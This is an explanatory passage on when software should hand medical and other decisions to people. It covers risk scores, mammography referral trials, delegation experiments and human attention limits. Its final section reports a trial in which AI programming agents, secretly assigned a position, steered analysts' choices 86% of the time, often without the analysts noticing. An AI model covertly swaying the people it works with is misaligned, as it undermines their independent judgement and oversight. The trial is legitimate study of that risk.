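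The theorem covers any class of algorithms, however complex, but the groups depend on the class. A more capable class may distinguish patients whom the first could not, leaving the doctor less to add. For algorithms that give yes-or-no answers, Alur and colleagues also show how to test whether the class could account for what the expert knows. If some algorithm in the class explained the whole connection between the expert's answers and the outcomes in each group, their covariance could not exceed √(α/2). With α at 0.02 the limit is 0.1, so the doctor in the example, whose covariance is 0.15, must have information that no algorithm in the class captures.

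However, informative answers are not always good decisions. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients are ill, and a doctor admits all 10 to hospital along with 45 of the healthy ones. The doctor is right 55 times, while a rule that sends everyone home is right 90 times. Yet the doctor's answers are informative, because nobody sent home is ill and 18% of those admitted are. The theorem correctly implies that these answers improve the estimates of risk, but not that the system should hand over the decision. If all errors count equally, h is well below s, but the doctor may be the better choice if missing an illness is much worse than an unnecessary admission.

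Alur and colleagues also consider the reverse arrangement, in which doctors decide when to follow a risk score. One doctor might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. The first needs a score that is accurate for patients without high blood pressure, the second needs one that is accurate for younger patients, and a single score may not be the best for both. If doctors could ignore the score in arbitrary ways, no hospital could collect enough data to satisfy them all. But if their habits follow simple rules, a hospital can choose the groups so that one score is close to the best in the class for every doctor. This guarantee weakens the less often a doctor follows the score, and it is meaningless for a doctor who almost never does.

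### Deciding whom to admit to hospital

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding from the earlier test of doctors' side information. The data cover 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. A doctor had to decide whether each patient's bleeding was serious enough for admission. The usual risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure into a number from 0 to 23.

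The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
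| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in the bail studies, because the hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back. Also, a specialist rather than the emergency doctor decided whether admitted patients needed a procedure, so the decision to admit them was less likely to automatically appear justified.

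The doctors were less accurate than most of the cut-offs in the table, mainly because they were cautious. But the earlier test had shown that they knew things the score left out. Alur and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. Swapping the doctors' two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two.

A doctor might know, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The score has no input for them, and the patient's electronic record may not mention them. The doctors did have extra knowledge, but it rarely changed which patient in a pair they got right. In the other 956 pairs, swapping made no difference because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome.

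Even with only nine inputs, it is hard to find where the doctors' judgement mattered. The 2,893 patients whom the researchers used to build their groups had 669 different combinations of inputs, most of them shared by only a few people. Testing the doctors on each combination would produce many false findings by chance.

The researchers therefore chose a simple class of algorithms, decision trees with at most three questions in a row, and looked for patients whom no such tree could tell apart. They started with a predictor of risk and corrected it until no tree could substantially improve it among patients with similar predictions. This produced seven groups of patients.

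The researchers then examined the other 724 patients. The doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes within these groups, so the doctors could distinguish between patients whom the trees could not. But adding the doctors' decisions to the prediction reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, and the researchers could not rule out that this reduction was due to chance. Both figures come from the same patients, so comparing the errors patient by patient might have detected a difference more easily than comparing the two figures' separate margins of error.

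With seven groups of patients, a hospital can decide for each group whether to admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor choose, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies. Under one cautious policy, the hospital admitted everyone in the highest-risk group and left the rest to the doctors. This automated 7.6% of the decisions without changing any results, because the doctors had admitted everyone in that group anyway.

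A bolder policy automated 86% of the decisions and let the doctors decide only in the group where their judgement added most. It admitted 97.4% of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and 53.6% of the other patients, compared with 77.0%. If bad outcomes were as common among the 724 patients as in the full data, the policy avoided about 100 unnecessary admissions but missed about seven more patients who needed care than the doctors did. Official guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients with bad outcomes, so the researchers warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use.

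Judging by the table, the doctors seem to have contributed little to this result. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 involves no doctors, and in the full data this rule admitted 97% of the patients with bad outcomes and 57% of the others. The bolder policy was slightly better on both counts, but the researchers chose it using results from the same 724 patients, which tends to make a policy look better than it is. Most of its advantage over the doctors came from being less cautious, and the hospital could have got that part of the advantage from the score alone.

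### Photographs and X-rays

Algorithms sometimes receive only part of what a person sees. Alur and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at photographs of groups who had just tried an "escape room", a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms used 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages.

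The researchers again used decision trees to form groups, this time with up to five questions in a row. The resulting predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best of four sets of human judges. The sets differed in how many solved examples they had seen beforehand, from zero to twelve. Yet in all three groups of photos, every set's guesses contained information that the trees had missed. The judges may have noticed facial expressions or posture, but the analysis can't show what they used.

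Finding the groups was easier for the chest X-rays because there were only eight algorithms. All eight reported a collapsed lung in 148 images (29.6% of the total), so their answers could not separate the ill from the healthy within that group, although the radiologists' answers could to some extent.

The Matthews correlation is a rescaled covariance, so it fits the theorem well, but it is less suitable for choosing who should decide. Counting the right answers among the ill and the healthy separately is more useful for that.

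| | Ill patients identified, of 106 | Healthy patients cleared, of 42 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 71.6% |
| First radiologist | 89 | 18 | 72.3% |
| Second radiologist | 77 | 20 | 65.5% |
| Third radiologist | 99 | 8 | 72.3% |

The first radiologist would have cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 collapses, a net gain of one correct decision. If missing a collapse is even a fifth worse than a false alarm, none of the three radiologists should take over the decision for this group.

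The readings are more useful as evidence. Before a radiologist looks, the chance of a collapse in the group is 72%. It rises to 79% if the first radiologist reports one and falls to 49% if the first radiologist sees none. Instead of sending patients home when the first radiologist sees no collapse, a hospital might use the 49% figure to decide who needs another scan. If the second radiologist reports no collapse, the chance is still 59%.

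Another limitation is that the analysis treats the algorithms' answers as a plain yes or no. If the algorithms also produce probabilities, some of the healthy patients may have had lower ones, and a stricter cut-off could have cleared them without a radiologist. The patients in the group would then be indistinguishable only because yes-or-no answers omit useful information.

Alur and colleagues found similar patterns for two other conditions, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). At least two of the radiologists did better than the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. The results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs suggested the same pattern, but there were too few data to be confident.

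The algorithms' answers identify the group of 148 in advance, but they can't separate the 18 healthy patients the first radiologist would clear from the 17 whose collapse that radiologist would miss.

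## Handing cases to doctors: simulations and trials

Medicine offers some of the best tests of whether a system hands over the right cases. A doctor and a program can read the same image separately. Hospitals keep old images and the doctors' original verdicts, so researchers can run a program on them and work out what would have happened if it had kept or handed over each case. A biopsy, a laboratory test or a later scan often shows who was right. Alur and colleagues had no such check for the 148 chest X-rays discussed earlier, and could only compare their radiologists with other radiologists.

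Breast screening is especially useful because many national programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which gives two human answers per case. The correct answer is still uncertain in some cases, because women whose mammograms look normal don't have biopsies. A cancer that both readers miss comes to light only if it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two rounds of screening.

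### Simulated doctors

The early tests of learning to defer used medical images but no doctors. Mozannar and Sontag, for example, tried their method on chest X-rays. According to MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in*, the system and expert together recognised enlarged hearts 8% better than either could alone, measured by AUC. The expert was a program whose skill and availability the researchers could adjust. Sontag said they had not yet tested the system with human experts.

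Such tests show that a method can find a pattern in human errors when there is one, but not that real doctors' errors follow a pattern a system could detect from the image. A simulated radiologist might be right on 95% of men's X-rays and 75% of women's, and a system would soon learn to hand over the men's. A real radiologist with the same average of 85% might make errors because of tiredness or an interruption, neither of which is visible in the image.

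### Replaying German mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used the decisions of real radiologists from a set of about 1.2 million past exams at eight sites in the German screening programme. Their software scores each exam from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer. It clears exams below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and refers the rest to a radiologist.

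The main test used 2,793 exams with cancer and 80,058 normal ones from two sites that had supplied no training data. The researchers weighted the results to reflect how common cancer is in screening. They compared the system with a single radiologist's original verdict, given before any discussion with colleagues.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Normal exams cleared without a radiologist |
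|---|---|---|---|
| Single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, set to save more work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, set to find more cancers | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The software alone found a smaller share of cancers than the radiologist and raised more false alarms, but referral in its main setting did better than the radiologist on both measures. If 600 of 100,000 women had cancer, referral in that setting would find about 16 more of the cancers than a single radiologist and raise about 1,000 fewer false alarms.

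The table also shows that the system referred a group of exams on which the radiologists did better than the software. On the exams it kept, the referral system gave the same answers as the software alone, because the software's single cut-off lies between the two thresholds. The whole difference between those two rows therefore comes from the referred exams, and it favours the radiologists by 5.2 percentage points on cancers and 3.0 on healthy women. Likewise, the difference between the referral system and the single radiologist comes from the exams the system kept, where the software did better on both cancers and healthy women. The system sorted exams by its own score alone, and the radiologists' records affected the sorting only when the researchers chose the thresholds.

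The test leaves out every cancer that both of the original readers missed, so the software could get credit for finding a cancer only if at least one of them had caught it. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept all the software's clearances and warnings. In practice, the software would offer a prefilled normal report, or show a warning after a radiologist had judged a suspicious exam harmless. Dismissing correct warnings would reduce the benefit.

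The rule held up fairly well at new sites. With the thresholds unchanged, it raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 4.0 percentage points at the six familiar sites and 2.6 at the two new ones. It raised the share of healthy women cleared by 0.5 points at the familiar sites and 1.0 at the new ones. Referral did not significantly lower sensitivity at any site or with scanners from any of three manufacturers, whereas the software alone did in some of these groups. However, all the sites belonged to one national programme, and the researchers excluded scanners from other manufacturers.

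### Learning when to trust the doctor

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that compares software and doctor more directly. It is designed to work with existing diagnostic software that a hospital can't modify, and it receives only the software's score for an image. CoDoC estimates whether the doctor or the software does better at each score, using past cases that include the score, the doctor's verdict and the true diagnosis.

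Suppose the software treats scores around 0.3 as "no cancer", and 2% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women get such scores. In past cases with these scores, doctors flagged 60% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women. Handing these cases to doctors would therefore find another 1.2% of all cancers and cause false alarms for another 0.5% of healthy women. A hospital that gives the two percentages equal weight should hand the cases over, but one that gives the false-alarm percentage three times as much weight should leave them to the software.

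This applies the full rule for handing over, with different losses for different errors, to groups of cases with similar scores. When the records contain few cancers, many pairs of thresholds fit equally well, and some will do badly on new cases. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. They counted any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, including cancers that both readers had missed. This helps explain why sensitivity is much lower than in the German data.

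| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC handed cases to the usual double reading, the combination found about as many cancers as double reading alone, with a third of the readings. The figures imply about 20% fewer false alarms, though the paper's abstract gives 25%. The paper also describes CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, but that version found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers in the test, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. The researchers' statistical tests allowed a loss of up to five percentage points before a result counted as worse, which is generous for a cancer screening programme.

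There is some evidence that CoDoC found cases in which the doctor was better. Among women over 70, the software raised more false alarms than the readers. CoDoC handed over more of these women's exams even though it did not receive their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the combination still did no better than the reader in this group.

With plenty of past cases, CoDoC's more elaborate rule gave nearly the same results as the simple thresholds of Leibig and colleagues. CoDoC did better on a small American dataset, where it matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, cleared 90.9% of healthy women instead of 84.5% and needed 53% fewer readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by three points.

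### When the score can't find the doctor's strengths

CoDoC's results for tuberculosis show the limits of using the score alone. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and a genetic test of sputum to establish who had tuberculosis. Five commercial programs had read the X-rays, and all five outperformed the radiologists. Handing some cases to a radiologist still raised the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but the radiologist had to read roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays.

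CoDoC did not significantly improve on the two best programs. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to hand over, and trained it on the same cases they tested it on. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on the software. The radiologists may still have been right in some cases that the programs got wrong, but those cases were scattered among others with similar scores. A rule that also used the image might have separated some of them.

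In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better than the software at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring of the liver, but worse at recognising early scarring. A model that decided when to involve a radiologist reduced the need for human readings by 73.7% to 92.0%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested their mammography software on exams from an American community screening centre, where it clearly did worse than before. They kept the software but refitted the rule for handing cases to radiologists, using 8,783 of the centre's exams, 139 of which showed cancer. On other exams from the same centre, the software and radiologists together cleared 3.2 percentage points more of the healthy women than radiologists alone did, with no significant loss of sensitivity and 55% fewer readings.

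This shows that a hospital can adapt the rule with local data, but not that a rule learned in England would have worked unchanged in the United States. The American radiologists also had extra information from three-dimensional images. CoDoC seems to transfer more easily to new doctors. In the English data, it improved on the sensitivity, specificity or both of every reader whose past decisions it had not used.

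### Trials in breast screening

Past data can't show how radiologists behave once software changes which images they read and what they see on them. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one read each of the others. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

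Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts.

| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
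| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

In a trial of AI support for cancer screening, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers. There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

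Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers but prevented at most a small number of interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without it. Some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI is strong evidence that software can reduce the number of human readings without increasing the number of missed cancers. It is weaker evidence about choosing between software and a doctor, because at least one radiologist read every exam. A score of 10 means that the estimated risk of cancer is relatively high, not that the estimate is uncertain or that a doctor would do better. The trial also had no group in which the same number of second readings went to randomly chosen women. Since the radiologists saw the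 software's marks, the extra cancers found could be due to those marks, the choice of exams for a second reading, or both.

Software updates can change which exams get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the program, including the one used in MASAI, on Norwegian exams. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave 87.1% a score of 10, and the newer one 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the share of these cancers that went to a single reader would therefore have halved, from 12.9% to 6.5%. Both versions gave scores below 10 to about 55% of interval cancers, so they did not flag many of the cancers that the human readers had also missed.

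Other studies have used software to send cases back to people after the normal readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each exam without seeing the software's results. If the software's score was high enough, the exam went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The software checked for possible human errors, and a group of doctors made the decision. The researchers found this better than conventional reading.

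In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software selected women at high risk of breast cancer from those with negative mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among high-risk women who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This result supports the software's choice of women for further tests, but because MRI provides information that a mammogram lacks, it is little evidence of when a doctor would read the same image better than software.

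A much larger trial under way in the United Kingdom will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites and use software in place of the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Because the trial removes the second reader from routine exams in general, it will test the software's accuracy more than its ability to choose cases.

### Assigning each X-ray to software or radiologist

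In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 radiologists to separate the effect of assigning cases from the effect of showing radiologists the software's results. They used chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read them with or without the software's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The software had only the X-ray.

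Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. The specialists had seen the clinical history, which may have put the software at a disadvantage, but the software was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the software's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It improved their accuracy when the software was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the software was unsure. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates about 4% closer to the standard. The radiologists therefore had useful extra information but did not combine it well with the software's probabilities.

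Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes, which together explain the results. They gave the software's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the software's result would multiply the odds by four if it were independent evidence. If it is independent, the combined probability should be 63%. If the software has only responded to the same shadow the radiologist saw, the probability should stay at 30%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would settle on about 40% in either case, which is too low if the evidence is independent and too high if it is shared.

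The researchers then looked for the best way to use the software's probability to assign cases. Each case could go to the software alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who saw the software's result. They set the cost of each human reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition.

When the software was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists did better than the software. So in this experiment, the cases the software was unsure about were, on average, the ones to hand over. The researchers established this by measuring how well both the software and the radiologists did, and the tuberculosis results show why they needed to measure both.

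For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the best policy depended on the cost assigned to a missed condition. Below about $100, the software should decide almost every case. At very high costs, radiologists should read 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing the software's result. Under that policy, errors cost less than when radiologists worked alone, and $4.90 of the $10 spent on each patient was saved.

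The best policy tends to keep software and radiologists apart because radiologists make mistakes when they combine the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, the best policy would show them the software's result in many more cases, but the software should still decide 21% of cases alone, even if a missed condition cost $10,000. Training might help radiologists combine the evidence better, and 48% of them already did better with the software's help.

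*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in an experiment on fact-checking. Under the best policy, the software decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest. People also saw the software's prediction, but this added almost nothing to the benefit of choosing the cases well.

The radiology policy assigns cases by the software's probability alone, so it can't recognise a patient whose clinical history would be especially useful to a radiologist. A rule that also considered how much was in the patient's notes might do better. The radiologists in the experiment read a mixture of cases, and they might expect more disease and read the images differently if a hospital sent them only those on which the software was unsure. All the patients came from one hospital system, so another hospital would have to check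 whether its own radiologists do better than the software at the same probabilities.

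## Experiments in which machines hand cases to people

Either the person or the machine can choose which of them decides a case. For example, a radiologist can pass a scan to the software, or the software can pass it to the radiologist. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared handing over cases in each direction on a single task. The researchers added further experiments before the paper appeared in a journal in 2022.

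Online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing among ten categories for each and earning five cents for every right answer. The AI was an older image classifier whose score for each category can be read as a probability. Its top scores averaged 0.769 and it got 77 of the 100 right, so its confidence was accurate on average.

One group of people worked alone. A second group could pass any photograph to the AI, and they knew its overall accuracy but not its answer. In the third arrangement, the AI passed a photograph to a person whenever its top score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone.

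| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could pass photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Whichever was right, chosen with hindsight | 89.9% |

The people who could delegate did only slightly better than those who couldn't, and the difference could be due to chance. The AI gained ten percentage points by delegating. It benefited even from people who were much less accurate than it. Only three of the 146 people paired with it brought the result below 77%.

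The AI's rule assumes that people are equally accurate on every photograph and ignores the time they spend. The first assumption was wrong, since the hindsight figure implies that people were right on about 13 of the 23 photographs the AI got wrong (56%), compared with about 76% of those it got right. But the AI's low scores identified its errors well enough to gain ten of the 13 points available. The threshold mattered little, since any value from 0.65 to 0.81 gave at least 84%.

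The rule also worked when the researchers lowered the resolution of the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone got 48% right. With a threshold of 0.50, the two together got about 63%.

### Why people delegated badly

Among photographs that at least 70% of people could classify, people handed the harder ones to the AI more often, as they should. They handed over about 18% of the other photographs regardless of difficulty, so one that only a fifth of people could classify went to the AI about as often as one that two thirds could.

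In a second experiment, 453 people also rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to delegate to the AI. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every photograph rated below 4, and the software did this automatically for a third group. The first group delegated 13% of photographs and the other two delegated 34%, but accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76.7% and 77.5% compared with 74.8% in the first group. No group was clearly more accurate than the AI alone.

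Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but lacked "metaknowledge", an accurate sense of what they knew. On the harder photographs, people's average certainty was almost unrelated to how many of them were right. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer and the AI's answer after each photograph didn't improve their delegation.

People's certainty still helped predict whether they were right. In the group that delegated freely, people were right on 87% of the photographs they kept and rated 4, and on 43% of those they rated 1. If answers rated 4 were equally accurate in the automatic group, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the photographs it received, far below its usual 77%. This is a rough estimate, because some people in the automatic group seem to have overstated their certainty to keep photographs. But it suggests a second reason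 for the small gain, which is that many photographs people doubted were also hard for the AI.

Information about the AI and the kind of task may help people decide what to delegate. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people who received this information delegated differently, and their joint results with the AI improved.

A weakness of the 87% figure is that nobody received a photograph from the AI. People in that group classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the rule would have used. The calculation assumes that people would do as well on a batch of photographs the AI was unsure about as they did on the same photographs in a mixed set.

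Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to testing this. In an experiment with 196 people, those who worked on images that an AI had delegated to them performed better and were more satisfied with the task. The researchers attribute this to greater self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task. But a system that considers both parties' abilities will also tend to give people images they are good at, which may explain some of the improvement even if they worked no better than before. The benefits appeared whether or not people knew about the delegation, though a short online task can't show how they would feel after a year of it.

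### When people have the last word

Most experiments on human–AI teams let the person decide after seeing the AI's answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

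The average hides two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, adding the AI improved on them by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, adding people made the results about 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. Two of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
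| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves. If so, human judgement about when to overrule a machine is least reliable on tasks where the machine is stronger. Those are also the tasks where it makes most sense for the machine to hand people only selected cases.

The meta-analysis is weak evidence against letting the machine choose which cases to hand to people, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems it covers. In Fügener and colleagues' experiment, the stronger party chose who handled each case, and the pair did much better than either alone.

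### The person who receives the case

A system that follows the full rule estimates h, the human's chance of being right, from records, usually of people doing their ordinary work. But someone who receives a case from a machine may have been doing something else just before.

The clearest evidence comes from driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control of a car travelling at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. They typically took about 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds, in which the car would travel about 800 metres.

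Drivers who take over from an automated car can have their hands on the wheel without being fully in control. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with less warning reacted sooner but drove worse.

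So h depends on how early the request arrives. Suppose a car has a 70% chance of handling a situation safely. An attentive driver might have a 95% chance, but a driver with five seconds' notice only 60%. The car should then hand over if it recognises the problem half a minute ahead, and otherwise deal with it alone, for example by slowing down. People who help robotaxis remotely also need time to understand a scene, but a stationary car can usually wait for them.

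Receiving only selected cases can also change how people judge them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images, a task a little like screening baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A system that refers mostly suspicious scans makes disease more common among the scans a doctor sees, so the doctor may miss a smaller share of it and raise more false alarms. Error rates measured before the system was introduced would then overstate the doctor's misses and understate the false alarms.

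Another problem is that people's attention can lapse during long periods without a case. In a 1940s experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. A system that alerts people when they are needed spares them much of this monitoring, but it can alert them only to problems it recognises, so they still have to watch for its confident errors. In an Inc. Russia article, a professor at Drexel University describes a similar risk in offices, where employees learn over months that checking an AI's work rarely changes anything, and are then responsible when it fails.

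Fatigue affects people who receive many cases as well as those who wait for a few. Deferral systems can learn from past answers how people change over a session, but those changes may be quite different once the easy cases are gone. Fügener and colleagues suggest that difficult photographs might be more stimulating than routine ones, and Hemmer and colleagues' results on satisfaction fit that idea, but neither experiment followed people through weeks of mostly hard cases.

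In the longer run, people may lose skills they no longer practise. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hardest parts and less practice for them. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the usual displays or recognising an instrument failure. These mental tasks are closer to what a person does after a machine hands over a difficult case.

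*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from medicine. It covers four Polish centres that had begun using software to detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. If the software caused the drop, a hospital that estimated h from the earlier records would overestimate it.

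Even without new technology, old figures for human accuracy can become badly wrong. When Fügener and colleagues repeated one of their conditions in 2021 with the same photographs and AI, people who could delegate got 53.4% right, compared with 74.0% in 2018. The researchers point to other reports of poorer work by online workers during the pandemic. With the old threshold of 0.717, the AI would have passed many photographs to people who were now less accurate on them than it was.

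### Seeing the machine's answer first

People's performance also depends on what the system shows them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this with wildlife photographs that a system had handed over to people. They varied whether people knew about the handover and whether they saw the system's prediction. People judged the photographs most accurately when they knew about the handover but did not see the prediction. A plausible reason is that the system's predictions were least reliable for these photographs.

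A randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how strongly an AI can influence experienced professionals. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked analysts to assess a fictional advice programme for farmers. Fifty of them used Claude Code, a programming agent. They had to choose between two reasonable methods at four points. One choice was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

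Each agent argued for an option secretly chosen by coin toss, but it could not misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Because the toss was random, they would have chosen it about half the time without the agents' influence. On that basis, the agents changed about 72% of the choices that would otherwise have gone the other way.

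Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the influence was strong on all four choices, from 81% for the scope of the evaluation to 92% for the measure of productivity. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

Many analysts did not seem to notice how much the agent had affected them. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, but only 15% said that an argument had come from the agent. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

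The effect on the recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured another option. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports one-sided p-values of 0.037 for the overall recommendation without adjustments and 0.069 in the main analysis. When they made their recommendations, the analysts had numerical results to compare with a fixed target, but the agent had already influenced how they calculated those results.

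The trial measured the agents' influence on the analysts rather than error, since both options were reasonable. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences. The analysts with an agent finished faster than 11 others who had chosen to work without one, and fewer of them made serious mistakes, but those 11 were less experienced on average. If a system had handed cases to the analysts with an agent for a second opinion, they would usually have supported whichever option had been picked by coin toss.

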